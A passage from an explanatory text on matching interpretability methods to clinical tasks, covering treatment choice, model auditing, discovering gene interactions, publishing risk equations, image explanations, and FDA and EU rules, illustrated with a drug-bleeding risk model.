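Doctors need to know about the interactions a model has learned for some decisions but not for others. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) argue that the reason for wanting an explanation should determine its kind. They give three such reasons. A hospital may want to verify that a model is fair or robust, or that it uses appropriate features. A clinician may have to justify a decision to a patient or colleague, which they call managing social interaction. A researcher may hope to discover something new.

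For verification and discovery, Markus and colleagues put fidelity first, meaning that the explanation should describe the model correctly and completely. They recommend a transparent model or, if a black box predicts substantially better, a second model that imitates the black box. For social interaction, they care more that the explanation is short and clear, so they recommend showing feature scores or similar past patients. They also think some models need no explanation, because a wrong prediction would do little harm or because the model has already been shown to work in practice.

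Imrie and colleagues start from the user instead. They list typical questions for five groups and match each question to a class of explanation.

| User | One typical question | Class of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Do the features the model uses make sense? | Feature-based |
| Medical researcher | How are the features related to each other? | Model-based |
| Regulator | What explicit equation could replace the model? | Model-based |
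| Clinician | What would changing this characteristic do to the prediction? | Counterfactual |
| Patient | What can I change to alter the prediction? | Counterfactual |

Van der Schaar made a similar division in a 2020 keynote. She said that clinicians want to know why a patient got a certain treatment, researchers want a hypothesis to test in the laboratory, and patients want to know whether to change their lifestyle (reported in VentureBeat, 2020).

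### What the two schemes leave out

Neither scheme deals properly with choosing a treatment. That task needs an explanation that is faithful, concerns one patient and is short enough to use in a consultation, so the task doesn't fit any of the three reasons Markus and colleagues give. It also needs evidence about causes, which no explanation of a model can supply alone. Imrie and colleagues give clinicians a question about changing a characteristic, but it is about how the prediction would change. They acknowledge that a counterfactual explanation can be causal for the model without being causal for the patient.

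Imrie and colleagues also list the question of how features relate to each other only for researchers. But a ward doctor deciding whether to stop the drug in the bleeding example needs to know that kidney impairment changes the drug's effect, and so does anyone checking the model for dangerous errors. Imrie and colleagues accept that one person may have several roles, which is a good reason to choose explanations by task instead of by job title.

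Markus and colleagues treat verification and discovery alike because both require explanations that are faithful to the model, but a discovery must also be true of patients. If a model has learned an interaction that does not exist in patients, a faithful explanation of it is useful to an auditor but misleads a biologist.

Six common tasks need different explanations:

| Task | Question | Explanation that answers it | Error to fear |
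|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one alert | Why is this patient's predicted risk high? | A short list of features, with interacting features shown together | Missing the feature that made the others count |
| Choosing a treatment | How much would this treatment change this patient's risk? | The treatment's effect in patients like this one | Mistaking a predictive interaction for a causal one |
| Auditing a model before use | Where could its predictions be dangerous? | Every curve and every interaction, plus individual cases | Checking single features or interactions but not both |
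| Finding biological or drug interactions | Which factors change each other's effects? | A list of interactions with a controlled error rate | Reporting noise, or a correlated stand-in for the true factor |
| Publishing a risk equation | How can anyone calculate this risk? | The formula itself | Testing one model and publishing another |
| Reading an image | What in the image supports this finding? | Regions or medical concepts | Finding the right region but assuming the wrong reason |

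### Explaining one alert

A doctor who receives an alert mostly needs to know which features mattered for this patient. A list of single features is usually enough if the doctor only wants to check whether the alert rests on sensible and correctly recorded facts. If two features interact strongly, the list can show them together on one line without getting much longer.

The amount of explanation should depend on the stakes and the time available. Chris Paton, a doctor at Oxford whom VentureBeat also quoted, said that less explanation is needed when the risk to the patient is lower. In an emergency, a doctor may have no time to read an explanation. Explanations are therefore most useful for serious decisions that can wait a few minutes. For the most urgent alerts, patients depend on the hospital's earlier testing of the model.

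Markus and colleagues also warn that the people who provide an explanation may have different goals from those who read it. A company may want doctors to trust its product, while a doctor wants to know when the product fails. A doctor is more likely to notice a mistake if an alert shows the evidence both for and against a high risk.

### Choosing a treatment for one patient

A feature can strongly affect a patient's risk without telling the doctor much about which treatment to choose. The doctor needs to compare the patient's risk with and without the treatment. According to the bleeding model, the drug adds about 3 percentage points to the risk for a non-smoker with healthy kidneys and 42 points for a non-smoker with kidney impairment. Kidney impairment is an effect modifier if those differences are causal, and it could be the most important fact for this decision.

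A model trained on hospital records can't establish that the interactions it learns are causal. If doctors gave a drug routinely to patients with healthy kidneys but only to the sickest patients with kidney impairment, the model could learn an interaction between the drug and kidney function even if the drug had the same effect on everyone.

A randomized trial avoids this problem because it assigns the drug at random within each group. It doesn't randomize kidney impairment, so it can't show that the kidneys themselves are responsible for a difference between the groups. A doctor who only has to decide about the drug doesn't need to know whether they are.

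Even in a trial, differences between subgroups are easy to find by chance. In the ISIS-2 trial of 1988, aspirin clearly reduced deaths after a suspected heart attack, but it appeared slightly harmful for patients born under Gemini or Libra. The researchers reported this result as a warning about subgroup analysis. Trial methodologists now use a checklist called ICEMAN, which Schandelmaier and colleagues published in 2020, to judge how credible such a claim is. For a single trial, it asks:

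1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a statistical test for interaction make chance an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few effect modifiers, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the effect modifier is a continuous measurement, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The third question rules out the common mistake of claiming an interaction because the treatment had a statistically significant effect in one group but not in the other. The second group may simply have been smaller.

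An interaction found by searching a black box does poorly on this checklist because nobody predicted it and the search may have covered hundreds of pairs. It can still be a good hypothesis for a later trial, but that trial may have to be large. Suppose a trial estimates a drug's average effect with variance V. If a fifth of its patients have kidney impairment and outcomes vary equally in both groups, the estimate has variance 5V for those patients and 1.25V for the rest. The difference between the two estimates then has variance 6.25V. To detect a difference as large as the average effect, with the same certainty, the trial would need about six times as many patients.

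This is why doctors often have to choose treatments without good trial evidence about effect modifiers. An interaction the model has learned can then be a reason to look for other evidence, such as the drug's labelling or studies of how the body clears it. The model's prediction for the same patient without the drug shouldn't be displayed as the expected result of stopping it.

### Auditing a model before use

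An auditor needs both kinds of explanation. In the pneumonia model, the error about asthma was in a single-feature term, while the reversed effect of age among patients with cancer was in an interaction. A transparent model makes auditing much easier, and it is Markus and colleagues' first choice for verification.

Individual cases are useful too. Imrie and colleagues suggest that regulators use similar patients and counterfactuals to look for local faults. An auditor could take a real record, add a serious diagnosis and check whether the predicted risk falls. A fall doesn't prove the model is wrong, since patients with that diagnosis may get better care, but it gives the auditor a specific prediction to review with a clinician.

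Explanations can't guarantee that a model is safe. Markus and colleagues point out that researchers can test many properties directly, including fairness, stability and accuracy at other hospitals. Direct tests are better evidence than explanations when they are possible, so an auditor should use explanations mainly to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

### Finding interactions in biology

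For discovery, researchers need to know which interactions a model has learned, and they need evidence that those interactions exist outside the model. Genetics is a good place to look for that evidence, because researchers can change genes in living cells. Geneticists call a non-additive effect of two or more genes epistasis. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (preprint 2023; *Nature Cardiovascular Research* 2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues looked for gene interactions that affect the mass of the heart muscle, which is abnormally high in cardiac hypertrophy.

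Their search had four steps:

1. A neural network measured the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in scans of 29,661 people from the UK Biobank research database.
2. Two standard analyses, which test one genetic variant at a time, narrowed about 15 million variants to 1,405.
3. A type of random forest learned to distinguish people with a high ventricular mass from people with a low one. Variants that often appeared on the same path through its decision trees became candidates for an interaction.
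4. The researchers grouped variants by their location in the genome and kept the interactions that passed a permutation test and were stable when they changed the definition of high and low mass.

Three interactions remained, all involving variants near the gene CCDC141. The other variants were near IGF1R, TTN and TNKS. The forest's accuracy was only 55%, where guessing would give 50%, although this was the best average result among the methods tried. A model this weak would be useless for predicting one person's heart mass, but it was good enough to suggest which genes to test.

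Euan Ashley, whose laboratory led the work, explains the next step in an article by Kay (2026), in *Behind the Science*: the only way to show causality is to manipulate the genes in cells. The team used heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, some carrying a mutation that causes an inherited form of hypertrophy and some healthy. They switched off genes with short pieces of RNA, first one at a time and then in pairs. A camera photographed the cells as they flowed through a narrow channel, and software measured them. The preprint gives these reductions in median cell size for the strongest of the three interactions:

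| Genes switched off | Diseased cells | Healthy cells |
|---|---|---|
| IGF1R | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| CCDC141 | 3.2% | No effect |
| Both | 8.5% | 9.3% |

The healthy cells show an interaction. Switching off CCDC141 alone did not change cell size, but switching off both CCDC141 and IGF1R reduced it by 2.7 points more than switching off IGF1R alone. In the diseased cells, the two separate reductions add up to exactly the 8.5% reduction from switching off both genes, so the medians show no interaction. But Wang and colleagues report statistically significant non-additivity in both kinds of cell. They also found that switching off both genes shrank large cells more than small ones, while switching off one gene did not. The interaction in diseased cells may therefore affect the spread of cell sizes rather than the median, but it is less convincing than the one in healthy cells.

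They report a similar non-additive result for CCDC141 and TTN. They did not test the interaction with TNKS in cells.

The experiment is much stronger evidence than the forest alone, but it tested the genes themselves by switching them off, while the forest found interactions between variants near those genes. Some of the variants near CCDC141 appear to affect a different gene, FKBP7. Wang and colleagues also studied only White British participants and had no second large group with both heart scans and genetic data, so they couldn't check whether the interactions replicated.

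Another drawback of their second step is that it ranked variants by their separate effects, so before the search for interactions began, it could have discarded two variants that matter only in combination. Anyone who first shortens a list of clinical features this way takes the same risk.

A pharmacologist looking for drug interactions in hospital records can follow the same sequence: search, control the error rate, replicate the finding and then intervene. Intervening is often harder with patients than with cells, because it is unethical to give people a drug combination just to confirm that it is dangerous.

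### How much do interactions improve clinical predictions?

If interactions rarely mattered in medicine, most clinical models could leave them out. One way to test this is to compare logistic regression, which usually has no interaction terms, with flexible models that can learn them. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. Machine learning did better in the other 137 comparisons, where weaknesses in the study design could have favoured it.

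Flexible models can also learn curves, so the review suggests that curves and interactions together added little in those studies. But half the studies had about 1,250 patients or fewer, which may be too few to learn interactions reliably. Still, pairwise interactions barely raised the AUROC even in the much larger readmission dataset that Caruana and colleagues used.

A small gain in AUROC doesn't mean that an interaction is unimportant for treatment. In the example population, where a fifth of patients have kidney impairment, half take the drug and a quarter smoke, the full bleeding formula has an AUROC of 0.763. The best logistic regression without the joint term has an AUROC of 0.749. The difference is small because only a tenth of patients have kidney impairment and take the drug, and the simpler model already ranks them as the most likely to bleed. But it gets the drug's effect badly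 wrong:

| Non-smoker with kidney impairment | Full formula | Without the joint term |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 7.6% | 16% |
| Risk with the drug | 50% | 40% |
| Difference | 42 points | 24 points |

A hospital that only wants to rank patients for closer monitoring could use either model. A doctor deciding about the drug would need the full formula, and its interaction would have to be causal.

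The importance of interactions also depends on the outcome. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* describes a method for testing whether a genetic variant interacts with the rest of the genome, without identifying its partner. The test detected interactions for urate, a substance in the blood that can cause gout, but not for body mass index. Interactions may still affect body mass index, since the test could miss many weak ones. Neither the clinical nor the genetic evidence supports a general rule about how much interactions matter.

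### Publishing a risk equation

Some medical bodies accept only models whose predictions anyone can calculate. Imrie and colleagues note that the American Joint Committee on Cancer, for example, requires explicit risk equations. An equation short enough to read can show both which features mattered for one patient and which interactions the model has learned.

A hospital that wants to publish an equation can fit one directly to its records or derive one from a black box. Alaa and van der Schaar think their method for deriving formulas suits only models with a small or moderate number of features. Imrie and colleagues describe researchers who went further and reduced a model with 115 variables to rules that used three.

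People might wrongly assume that the equation is as accurate as the model it came from. If clinicians are going to use the equation, researchers have to test it on new patients. They also need to publish the units of each measurement, the coding of each category, the period the risk covers and the population that supplied the data. Without those details, two hospitals could calculate different risks from the same equation.

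### Reading an image

A single pixel has no medical meaning, and an interaction between two pixels has hardly any, so both notions of interpretability need larger units. A region can show a radiologist where the evidence is, as the selections from chest X-rays did, but not what the network detected there.

Concept-based explanations address that second problem by testing whether the network's internal state reflects a concept the user chooses, such as a suspected shortcut. For example, Imrie and colleagues cite research on whether surgeons' skin markings affected a network's recognition of melanoma. A developer could collect photographs with and without the markings and test for them as a concept. A positive result would show that the network detects the markings, but usually not how much they contributed to a diagnosis. Editing the markings out of a photograph and running the network again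 would test that more directly.

The kind of explanation needed also depends on what the software is for. If it decides which patients a radiologist sees first, the radiologist needs to know why it prioritized a given patient. If it acts as a second reader, the explanation has to help settle a disagreement, so it should show the evidence for the finding that the radiologist missed or rejected.

### What US and EU rules require

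In late 2026, neither US nor EU rules prescribe a particular explanation method for clinical software. In the United States, the main question is whether the law treats the software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, sets out four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

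1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

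The fourth condition comes closest to requiring interpretability. The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values, and putting the most important information first to avoid overload. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. They don't include Shapley values or a list of interactions.

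The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency would not enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from standard measurements, but it would actively oversee the same software as a device if it predicted a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

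The guidance also treats known drug interactions differently from newly discovered ones. Software that warns of a drug interaction can fall outside the device rules if it relies on current FDA-approved labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. An alert based on an interaction that a hospital's own model has just found would not obviously qualify.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This covers AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules for these devices until 2 August 2028. Until then, medical device law still applies. Systems already on the market by that date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those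 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit requirements in the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would also make device law the main framework for medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

### A decision procedure

A hospital can choose an explanation in five steps:

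1. Write down the decision that someone will make with the explanation.
2. Ask whether that decision depends on how the model behaves or on what would happen to patients. If it depends on patients, look for causal evidence and use the model only to suggest where to look.
3. Compare a transparent model with the black box on new patients. If they predict about equally well, use the transparent one.
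4. To explain one prediction, show a short list of features and group those that interact. To explain the whole model, show its curves and its interactions.
5. Before anyone relies on the explanation, test for the error that would do the most harm in this task.

The third step is already done for the bleeding model, because its formula is transparent. The other steps lead to different explanations for a ward doctor, a pharmacologist and a regulator.

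The ward doctor has a non-smoking patient with kidney impairment who takes the drug. The screen should show a predicted risk of 50% and a single line that attributes the increase to kidney impairment and the drug together. It can add that the model predicts 7.6% for a similar patient who doesn't take the drug. Unless causal evidence supports the interaction, the screen should also warn that stopping the drug may not reduce the risk by that much. The doctor could check the labelling, consider an alternative drug or ask a pharmacist. The most harmful error would be a list that left out kidney impairment, since the doctor might think the drug was as safe for this patient as for anyone else.

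The pharmacologist wants to know whether the interaction is real. A useful report would give the predicted risk for all four combinations of kidney status and drug use, the number of patients in each, and the size of the interaction in both log-odds and percentage points. The pharmacologist should check whether the interaction appears in another hospital's records and whether anaemia could explain it instead. If both checks support the interaction, researchers could run a small study without waiting for patients to bleed, by measuring the drug's level in the blood of patients with and without kidney impairment. A higher level in patients with impairment would suggest that their kidneys clear the drug too slowly.

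The regulator should receive the whole formula, its intended use and the results of tests on new patients. Three yes-or-no features have only eight possible combinations, so the regulator can check every prediction the model could make. For a model with 31 features, the regulator would instead need a selection of curves, interactions and test cases. The regulator also has to know whether the model predicts bleeding within a day or within a year, because under the FDA's guidance that could determine whether the software counts as a device that needs active oversight.
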